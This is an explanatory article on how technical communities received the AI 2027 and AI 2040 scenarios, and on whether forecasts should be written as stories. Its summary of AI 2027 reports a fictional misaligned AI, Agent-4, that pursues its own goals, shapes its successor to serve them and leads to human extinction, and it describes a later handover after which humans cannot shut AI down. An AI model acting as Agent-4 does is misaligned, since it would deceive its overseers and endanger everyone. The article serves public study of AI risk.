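# How technical communities received and criticised published AI scenarios

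## The scenario documents and the terms of the dispute

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a scenario document is a published account that describes one possible course of AI development or policy step by step, with dates. The best-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, a small American research nonprofit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems might go from unreliable office assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, in under three years. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Programmers, AI researchers, forecasters and economists have argued at length about both documents' use of story form, their dates and their economics, and about whether any government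 would do what *AI 2040* recommends.

*AI 2027* is a forecast scenario, meaning its authors thought something like it might well happen. *AI 2040* is a recommendation scenario, meaning its authors think something like it should happen, though they do not expect it to.

Both documents are scenarios rather than probability forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of some event by 2030 is counting every way the event could happen, and anyone can later check a series of such forecasts against what happened. A scenario describes a single path in detail. Readers can then see how one step would lead to the next, but that exact path is very unlikely because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. A scenario also differs from a policy paper, whose writers argue for certain measures, usually without working through what rivals, voters and companies would do in the years after adoption.

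Governments also use scenarios, but mostly of a different kind. For the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, officials chose six critical uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve, and combined them in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. They left out any action by the UK government so that policymakers could test policies against each future, and they expect the real future to mix elements of several. Such a set is harder to prove wrong than the predictions of Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who said what would happen in specific months, such as March 2027.

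### *What 2026 looks like* (2021)

The series began with *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post that gave an imagined history of the years 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published it on 6 August 2021. He wrote the story of 2022, took it as given, wrote the story of 2023, and so on. He worked forwards because he thought most authors arrange events to reach an ending they already know, which is not how real events unfold.

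Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a "Vignettes Workshop". He said it was as realistic as he could make it, and that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. At several points he kept a step that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he asked anyone who later held this against him to produce a similarly detailed story that they had written in 2021.

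Kokotajlo meant to continue to the end, whether utopia or extinction, but later wrote that he "chickened out", in a note reposted by the forum user Manuel. His job was another reason he stopped. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay, which limited what he could say in public until he left in 2024. By then the essay had held up well enough to establish his reputation as a forecaster.

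Other people wrote similar work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. The essays extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to AI that could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and they also drew technical replies. Alexander also mentions earlier concrete scenarios by L Rudolf L and Josh C.

### *AI 2027* (April 2025)

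After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Five people signed it on 3 April 2025: Kokotajlo; Alexander; Thomas Larsen, founder of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Lifland described how they divided the work in AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level plot. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, Dean worked on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them engaging.

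The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act for governments and companies.

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds AIs that are good at AI research so that each generation helps to build the next. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, which AI 2027 calls a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers only algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about 5 times faster.

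In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and OpenBrain then has a Chinese competitor close behind. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, the first "superhuman coder", and runs 200,000 copies, which *AI 2027* equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only about four times faster than before, because coding labour has diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks. By September, with 300,000 copies of Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week.

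An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The authors divide the one they describe into four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human's coding work in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
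| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The forecast estimates each gap from how long human researchers would need to cross it alone and how much the AIs would shorten the work. For the first gap, from coder to researcher, its guess is 3.5 years of human work and a multiplier that rises exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way. Let p be the fraction of the gap already crossed. The multiplier is then 5 × 5^p, and the time needed is 42 months times the average of 1/(5 × 5^p) as p runs from 0 to 1, or about 4.2 months. The forecast gives about four months, and the story allows five. Without help from AI, crossing the same gap would take until the autumn of 2030.

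*AI 2027* instead bases its date for the superhuman coder on time horizons, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to the summary of METR's findings in the text that Manuel reposted, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months from 2024 on. *AI 2027* starts from a horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of four months, assumes that each doubling is 15% easier than the last, and estimates that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a little over one year at 80% success.

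A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 4,000 times half an hour, so going from one to the other takes roughly twelve doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the twelve take 48 months and end in the spring of 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, they take about 23 months and end in early 2027. Growth with ever-shorter doublings is called superexponential, and in this calculation it accounts for the entire difference between 2027 and 2029.

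Very little of the story up to this point depends on people outside OpenBrain using its products. The company keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, only in July 2027. The US Department of Defense, an early customer, is slow to adopt AI because of its procurement rules. Economists call the adoption of a technology by firms, governments and households diffusion, and they generally expect it to take time. An intelligence explosion inside one company's data centres could happen much faster than diffusion. This is one reason why people who study AI research and people who study economies can look at the same model and disagree about how the coming decade will go.

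Researchers at OpenBrain then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, they carry on. Agent-4 builds its successor to serve its own goals, people hand over more and more decisions to the AIs, robot factories multiply in 2028, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, and humanity survives. Alexander expected that even with aligned AI, power would by default end up with at most a few dozen people from technology companies and the US executive branch.

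The authors wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like from roughly the same starting point, and Lifland told AXRP that they also worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them. The slowdown ending is therefore not a recommendation, and the authors warn readers on the front page not to take it as one.

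Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, security, the goals AIs might have, timelines (when the superhuman coder arrives) and takeoff (how fast things move afterwards). Dean's figures for computing power were ready early and went more or less directly into the plot. The supplement on goals began as a list of hypotheses, from which the authors chose one. The timelines and takeoff supplements came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of it, and Lifland says they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Readers who assume that a model produced the story are therefore partly wrong about the order of work.

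### What the authors claimed, and the difference between a mode and a median

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and state predictive accuracy as their goal. Lifland later said it was as plausible as they could make it at that level of detail. They wrote down roughly what they thought most likely on the large questions (dates, misalignment, government involvement), but for the small ones they picked something and moved on. He recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AIs would have the particular goals the scenario gave them.

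He also pointed out that a story made only of likely steps would be strange. If there is a 3% chance of some wild event in any given month, the most likely outcome each month is that nothing wild happens, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. An author who always writes down the most likely next step therefore describes a future that is too uneventful. Lifland thinks the team probably erred in that direction.

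The same gap between the likeliest item and the overall picture affects the date in the title. Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief about when some AI milestone will arrive like this (the numbers are invented):

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 22% | 27% |
| 2028 | 18% | 45% |
| 2029 | 13% | 58% |
| 2030 | 10% | 68% |
| 2031 | 7% | 75% |
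| 2032–2035 | 12% | 87% |
| Later or never | 13% | 100% |

Her mode, the most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely, is in 2029. She can consider 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at nearly three to one against reaching the milestone that year. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed for decades, and the long tail of later dates makes the median later than the mode.

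When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could automate basically all human work. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode. Alexander explained this on Astral Codex Ten on the day of release. He suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and one reason he gave for keeping the date was that changing it would have been annoying. The front page was less clear, and in November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

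How much later depends on the milestone. *AI 2027* gives its authors' medians for the superhuman coder as 2028 to 2030. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites the later project's website for medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 to 2035 for his co-authors. If someone quotes "the *AI 2027* median" without naming the person and the milestone, it could mean any year from 2028 to 2035.

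### *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026)

The second long scenario appeared on 9 July 2026, listing six authors in this order: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Press coverage tended to put Kokotajlo first, but Hamamoto, a consultant whose guide follows the document through its revisions, notes that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that he wrote some passages but chose not to be listed as an author, partly so that he could discuss the scenario more freely. The main text is 90 pages long and has more than a dozen supplements, and the team has kept revising it.

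In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo gave "scenario scrutiny" as the reason for presenting a policy recommendation as a story. He argued that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody writes out in detail what they would involve and what would follow. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tested their own plan this way. They recommend the plan and present its consequences in the story as predictions. They deliberately make one large assumption, that the American government makes only good choices. Everyone else, including China, acts in their own interest and tries to thwart America when that benefits them.

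Without the plan, superintelligence in this story arrives around 2030. That year comes from Larsen's estimate, when the project started, that there were roughly even odds of AI having fully automated AI research by then. The earlier date of 2027 had a similar origin. Kokotajlo expects somewhat faster progress.

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. In 2029 the new president proposes an international agreement and China accepts, out of fear of the technology and of losing the race. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors check them, and all new training stops for a time while people go on using the models that already exist. Most other countries join by the end of the year. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

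- Buy time: slow down whenever safety requires it.
- Total research transparency: make AI research and training methods public.
- Diffuse AI broadly: let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. "Diffuse" here refers to who can build advanced AI, which is narrower than the economists' sense.
- Reversibility: make progress through larger amounts of computing power and hold back new algorithms, since a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an idea.

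The agreement is backed by the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction". As Hamamoto describes it, each country builds its new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each side would move to seize the other's centres, and each would destroy its own computing capacity rather than let the other capture it. From 2030 the two governments set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. The economy grows faster than ever before, and the government charges for the use of AI and robots to fund a Citizen's Dividend, an income for every citizen. In 2035, when AIs match the top human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the limit. For the next five years researchers use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people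 intend.

The handover comes in 2040. Regulators relax the limits, and AIs take over institutions until humans can no longer shut the systems down. Alexander says the AIs take final control of matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments still make day-to-day policy. He says the move to superintelligence follows soon afterwards for the sake of narrative flow, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they asked for that long to be sure of their work.

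The authors also sketch what else the United States might do in 2029. Under Plan B, it sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American company gives up some of its lead to work on safety. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with as little as 1% of resources going to safety. That scenario begins in early 2030 with the automated coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence follows about a year later. Hamamoto reports the probabilities that five of the authors give to each plan: 3% to 15% for Plan A, 8% to 15% for Plan B, 10% to 20% for Plan C (with a further 8% to 25% for a version that adds domestic regulation) and 25% to 50% for Plan D. All five consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland, who wrote the comparison, estimates a 72% chance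 of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is quite confident in the ranking.

One of the alternatives, Plan S, is a full shutdown of frontier AI development. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, their own recommendation, and one of them said so to a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would resume with less safety research done than under Plan A.

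## Where the documents were debated and what each forum stressed

Most of the written argument over *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* took place on a few websites with very different readers. On Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, many commenters doubted the premise or the authors. On LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers post, people argued more about particular steps in the scenarios, often with the authors. Staff of AI companies and safety organisations mostly responded to *AI 2040* in short public posts.

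### Hacker News

Hacker News readers began discussing the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues on the day it came out. The thread reached 949 points, which roughly reflects how many users voted for it, and 621 comments. Twenty of the top-level comments, meaning those that respond to the scenario itself and not to another reader, give a rough idea of what people cared about. This is how they divide if each counts once, under its main subject:

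| Main subject | Comments (of 20) |
|---|---|
| What the technology can and cannot do | 5 |
| The authors' standing, and who gains from such predictions | 5 |
| Fiction posing as analysis | 4 |
| Thanks, or a defence of the research | 2 |
| The portrayal of China | 1 |
| Competition between AI companies | 1 |
| Concentration of power | 1 |
| No view on whether it is realistic | 1 |

Only three of the twenty comments praised the scenario or defended the thinking behind it. All twenty appear below the most upvoted comments, so the proportions may not hold for the whole thread.

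The bluntest technical sceptic was ahofmann, who called everything in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario "horse manure", predicted that AGI would not happen and invited everyone to check back in two years. The comment drew 39 replies. ahofmann, who writes PHP software for a living, explained that AI-written code often took longer to fix than to write by hand. In one example, a colleague's 50 lines of generated code did the job of a single page element. Other readers had similar stories or pointed to limits outside the models. A university student had needed four or five attempts to get two chatbots to draw a chart, and siliconc0w thought nobody could build enough power stations by 2027. Two people asked ahofmann and the other sceptics why progress would stop roughly where it was.

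These complaints were about the models of spring 2025. By July 2026 a reader of the same site was describing AI agents that write, test and deploy whole applications over several hours, though another blamed AI-written code for outages at large companies.

The comments about the authors were harsher. superconduct123 asked why the biggest predictions always come from people who aren't deep in the technical side. Someone replied with the team's credentials, including Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, and others said these were the credentials of people who talk about technology for a living. resource0x claimed that such articles appear whenever shares of Nvidia, Google or Microsoft fall. Another reader, zvitiate, found it suspicious that humanity's fate should depend on whether people listen to AI safety researchers for a few months.

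Readers who called the scenario fiction meant different things. infecto, who stopped reading partway through, objected that the changing figures displayed beside the text were all invented. ks2048 did not believe the White House would react sanely to events. ikerino found the opening reasonable but the rest too fast, and wanted to read about the slowest plausible pace. ddp26 pointed out that the research supplements give ranges of dates, which are consistent with a similar story taking eight to ten years.

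The portrayal of China led to a longer argument. porphyra called the scenario "sinophobic" for suggesting that Chinese companies would keep falling behind unless they stole American work. Another reader replied that the authors were writing for influential people who resist caution because they want to beat China, and that a story in which slowing down helps America win might persuade them to take alignment seriously.

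In the most careful exchange, mchusma joked that by 2030 even the "slowdown" ending has a robot economy, a cure for ageing and work on a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's energy output. Aurornis replied that the authors had drawn the exponential curve they wanted and then imagined events to fit it, ignoring how hard chips are to manufacture.

joshjob42 answered with figures from the supplement on computing power. By late 2027 OpenBrain would be running its AIs on about 10,000 specialised chips, equal to roughly a million of Nvidia's H100s. If a model as good as a human researcher needs a tenth of an H100 to think at human speed, each specialised chip can run 1,000 copies, and all of them together can run ten million. joshjob42 considered the hardware figures reasonable but thought that the AIs might need ten, a hundred or even a thousand times more computing power than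 the authors assumed. At a thousand times, the ten million researchers shrink to ten thousand. tsurba, who claimed to be a machine-learning researcher, thought that training data, model size, easy algorithmic ideas and computing power were all near the end of their fastest growth.

When *AI 2040* reached Hacker News in July 2026, more of the argument was about money and government, partly because the document is mostly about policy. One reader thought the authors had never understood the economy, and argued that if more than a tenth of workers lost their jobs and the rest took pay cuts, the investment that AI development depends on would disappear. None of the twenty comments from April 2025 had made that their main objection. The charge of drawing curves to fit had also become more specific. One reader said several people had shown that the *AI 2027* model gives the authors' preferred answer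 whatever the inputs.

Others thought *AI 2040* described a world police state, or was written by people who had never spent a month in a developing country. A long exchange began with a claim that dislike of AI companies would do more to halt AI than fear of superintelligence would. It later turned into an argument about whether golf courses are a worse use of land and water than data centres.

One reader noticed an apparent contradiction: under Plan C, secret AI projects become easier to hide because they need fewer and fewer people, yet Plan A relies on data centres being large enough to see from space. Another replied that under Plan A governments start tracking chips while they can still find most of them, a chance they have missed under Plan C. When somebody asked whether humanity had ever agreed not to pursue a line of knowledge, others suggested biological weapons, human cloning and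 the pause on some genetic engineering that scientists adopted around the Asilomar conference of 1975. One of the authors also clarified Alexander's part in the writing.

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist movement, an online community that began with an interest in clear reasoning and worried about AI before most people did. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Members of the AI Futures Project use both sites. When the project released *AI 2040*, it listed responding to comments and critiques as its next task.

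Critics on LessWrong can often get an answer from the people they criticise. Randaly (2025), *Comments on "AI 2027"*, is a nine-minute critique posted on 11 April. One of its early complaints was about the gap between the scenario's title and its authors' median forecasts. Lifland replied to that point first and promised to address the substance within days. Of the 14 comments under the post, Randaly wrote six, another user wrote five, and two of the scenario's authors wrote the rest, Lifland two and Dean one.

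LessWrong users also answered critiques from elsewhere. The writer SE Gyges read *AI 2027* as a variation on OpenAI's business plan, noting that a company would benefit if the government closed its competitors and let it absorb their staff and hardware. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a user who signs as S.K. answered SE Gyges's essay point by point. Where the essay argued that high test scores don't translate into useful capabilities, S.K. cited OpenAI's own rating of GPT-5's capability in biology and chemistry as "High".

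People who accept that superintelligence is possible can still find *AI 2040* implausible because they expect superintelligence to arrive sooner, which is the opposite of the usual objection on Hacker News. The blogger Zvi collected dozens of responses to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In the comments on LessWrong, one reader described an exchange with Kokotajlo about the plan's 14 years of rapid progress. The reader did not believe that millions of AIs as capable as top human experts could work for years without producing superintelligence, and expected it within just a few years under something like Plan A.

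On Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander had described Plan A as a wish list, a reader asked how the plan would adapt if progress turned out slower than the authors expect, since the best preparations might then be quite different.

The EA Forum's thread on the AI Futures Project's new scenario was much smaller. Toby Tremlett opened it on 10 July 2026, when he had read only a little of the text, and offered no opinion yet. The first commenter, huw, had always struggled to understand who these documents are for. In huw's view, politicians don't know or care about acausal trade (roughly, bargaining between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other), and huw suspected that much of the text was too strange to persuade anyone who works in ordinary politics. Someone replied that politicians' staff probably read it, and that a famous scenario makes its authors more likely to be taken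 on as advisers.

### A hostile reading on Lemmy

Lemmy is a network of independently run discussion sites, and some of its users are openly contemptuous of the rationalist movement. In July 2026, one of these users posted a long attack on *AI 2040*, quoting the text passage by passage and replying each time that the subject doesn't work that way. The replies covered eleven subjects, including American politics and regulation.

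Much of the Lemmy post is mockery, and the replies treat the authors' circle as a cult or worse. But the writer discusses more of the plan's mechanisms than most Hacker News commenters did. Under the agreement, each side would install devices in the other's data centres to verify that nobody is training new models. The writer argues that no competent security department would accept a rival's monitoring equipment on its network, and recalls that fear of spying long obstructed nuclear inspections. The writer also doubts that inspectors could tell training from ordinary use without monitoring everything, especially if future AIs keep learning while they work. Each power would also build data centres within reach of the other's forces, which the writer compares to asking West Germany to host Soviet nuclear infrastructure.

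This writer considered the later chapters dull science fiction. Others used the label more kindly. *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, placed the story halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty.

### Researchers and company staff on Plan A

The AI safety researchers whom Zvi quotes were much friendlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, called it at least the best plan anyone had written up, unlikely to happen but worth pushing for. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at the safety research group Redwood Research, thought it was the best summary of the range of possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe.

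Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, first felt that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that the plan was the best available. He hoped to see more such work from the people most determined to build AGI.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI did not agree with everything in the document but found it very thoughtful. He particularly liked its proposals to spread information and access widely instead of restricting them to AI companies, governments and chosen partners. Plan A would require his employer to publish its training methods.

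Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, said it was the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubted that it would work as written and valued it mainly because attempting it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

Others disagreed with the project more fundamentally. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, preferred muddling through to having a plan. He thought people's reactions depended mostly on whether they were more afraid of AIs, companies or governments taking over. The technology writer Ramez Naam considered the proposals authoritarian in effect, though not in intent. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the project so implausible that he did not know where to start. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network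 Ethereum, said that the two sides had incompatible pictures of how fast AI would advance and that he had no idea which was right.

Zvi, who did not endorse Plan A as written but wanted people to work on it seriously, also thought this was the main disagreement. He believed anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan and say so plainly.

### Who was speaking, and the positions they took

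These discussions don't measure opinion among programmers or researchers in general, because people with strong feelings are more likely to comment. Most Hacker News users write under pseudonyms, so nobody can easily check whether tsurba does machine-learning research. Many commenters had not read much of what they were judging. ddp26 complained in April 2025 that commenters were reacting to the story and ignoring the research behind it, and Zvi predicted that most people would know Plan A only as a few key sentences.

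LessWrong commenters and safety researchers knew the material better but were also closer to the authors. Richard Ngo had helped improve drafts of Plan A before he published a critique of its "selective optimism". Hacker News users noticed this kind of closeness too. One told a defender of *AI 2027* that following Alexander's blog made them biased, then admitted to agreeing with Alexander and sharing the bias.

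An objection means more when people with little else in common raise it. Readers on Hacker News and Lemmy doubted that governments would behave as the scenario requires, and so did some people who found the technical forecast plausible. The table gives the main positions and some of the people who took them.

| Position | Held by |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon, and Plan A is the best response so far | The authors; Hobbhahn |
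| Parts of Plan A are good, especially its openness | Barak |
| The danger is real, and Plan A is mainly useful as a route to a shutdown | Soares |
| Plan A would not delay superintelligence until 2040 | The LessWrong reader who debated Kokotajlo |
| Superintelligence is not close | Lee; ahofmann; tsurba |
| Nobody can yet tell how fast AI will advance | Buterin |
| The controls would lead to authoritarian government | Naam; some Hacker News readers |
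| Muddling through is better than following a plan | Krier |
| Governments would not behave as described | The Lemmy writer; ks2048 |
| Mass unemployment would cut off the money for AI | Hacker News readers in July 2026 |
| The predictions serve AI companies or their investors | SE Gyges; resource0x |

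## The case for and against writing forecasts as stories

Some Hacker News readers dismissed *AI 2027* because it was a story. The AI Futures Project has defended telling forecasts as stories at some length, but some people who share most of the authors' beliefs about AI have criticised the format.

### What writers and critics gain from a dated story

The authors' main argument is that writing a plan out as a story exposes its weak points, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an AI Futures Project essay from when the team was preparing Plan A, makes this argument most fully. The team wants anyone proposing an AI policy to ask at every step what happens next.

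A government might plan to retrain workers displaced by AI because workers displaced by earlier waves of automation found new kinds of jobs. Someone who writes this plan as a story in which AI can do all office work has to say which jobs the workers move into, whether there are enough of them, and how long the AIs need to solve robotics and take those jobs too. The team expects the proposal to fail at that point.

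Liability law, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, gets similar treatment. Suppose such a law exists in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain, with a Chinese competitor two months behind, suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't help much with the choice the company faces. A supporter of liability can answer that criminals misusing AI are a more likely danger than this scenario. The authors welcome that answer because both sides then know what they disagree about.

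The best evidence for writing forecasts as stories is a change the authors made to their plan while doing so. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but as they wrote, they noticed that much of the technology needed to verify compliance did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and changed what they wanted governments to do now.

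The team also checks whether the world in a story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. One reader of the essay thought Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls seemed to come from ego or whim, and objected that the test fails with leaders like him. The team allows for irrational actors but wants the writer to state why someone isn't following their incentives.

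Kokotajlo gave more personal reasons in Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), a podcast interview about the format. In one of the war games for *AI 2027*, the players had their AIs invent reliable lie detectors for humans. Treaties became much easier because each country could question the other's leaders daily about cheating. The president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said his team hadn't thought about any of this until it happened in the game. That is a good reason to play such games, but it doesn't show that the ideas they produce are true. Nobody has compared those ideas with what the same people would have thought of while writing an ordinary essay.

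He also values dates because they let people settle arguments. If two people each spend a couple of hours writing a dated scenario, they can find the year in which their stories diverge and later check who was right. At one workshop, participants wrote for three hours, then taped their scenarios to a wall in order from fastest to slowest. The practice hasn't caught on much outside such events. The project's public contest drew about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor.

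*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), by members of the project, goes further and adapts Churchill's joke about democracy, calling scenarios the worst way to make AI policy recommendations except for all the others. It says the others let writers avoid "making any real claims at all about the future". Kokotajlo similarly complained that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had no dates and assumed that someone would solve alignment. Many policy papers do avoid real claims about the future, but forecasters who publish probabilities for specific questions make claims that are easier to score than any story.

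On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Plan A sets a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, Alexander wants people to ask how the politician expects things to end up and whether that would be as good as Plan A. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81* describes the document similarly, as the start of a conversation that forces everyone else to say what their plan is.

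Plan A has an advantage in that comparison because it assumes a wise American government, while a rival proposal has to work with the existing one. A fair test would assume the same government for both. The project itself makes a more modest comparison, to a builder who has to submit a blueprint when bidding for a contract but doesn't win the contract just for having one.

### Likely steps and unlikely stories

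The oldest objection to detailed forecasts is that each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Sun raised this with Kokotajlo, who agreed that the probability of exactly his scenario was "extremely small". But he expects events to broadly resemble the story, and he thinks people learn from it anyway.

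The steps in a good story aren't independent. If the first is 80% likely and each of the other nine is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain is about 50% likely. Some steps also aren't necessary for the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese spies could fail to steal Agent-2 and the intelligence explosion could still happen. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely superintelligence is.

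A more serious problem is that details make a story feel more likely when they should make it feel less likely. In the classic experiments, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In their best-known question, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

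Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) describes another experiment that avoided the word "probable", which the students may have understood differently. Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in rolls of a die with more green faces than red ones. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra green at the start, so the shorter one had to appear whenever the longer one did. Most students still bet on the longer one, whose proportion of greens was closer to the die's.

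The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982, with 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The typical estimates were about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so adding the invasion made the forecast seem more than three times as likely.

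Some readers have defended the analysts on the grounds that each group saw only one statement, so the second group learned of a possible cause that the first might not have considered. Tversky and Kahneman mentioned this mechanism themselves. The same argument is a partial defence of scenarios. Someone who had never thought about AIs doing AI research may be right to expect superintelligence sooner after reading *AI 2027*, though not to think the story more likely than superintelligence arriving by any route at all.

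Philip Tetlock reported a related problem among political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had specialists estimate the chances of different futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, then work through scenarios leading to each one. Their estimates rose for one future after another, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

The experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who were open-minded and self-critical, were more prone to this than the more doctrinaire hedgehogs. Yet the foxes consistently did better in his forecasting study as a whole, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. Open-mindedness is useful when forecasters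 are responding to real events, but a vivid story is not that kind of evidence.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny. It warns that people rate easily imagined events as more likely, and it calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Its remedy is to write more scenarios. But Tetlock's experts considered several futures and still overestimated their likelihood, so writers also need to give their scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%. *AI 2040* partly did this by including probabilities for Plans A to D.

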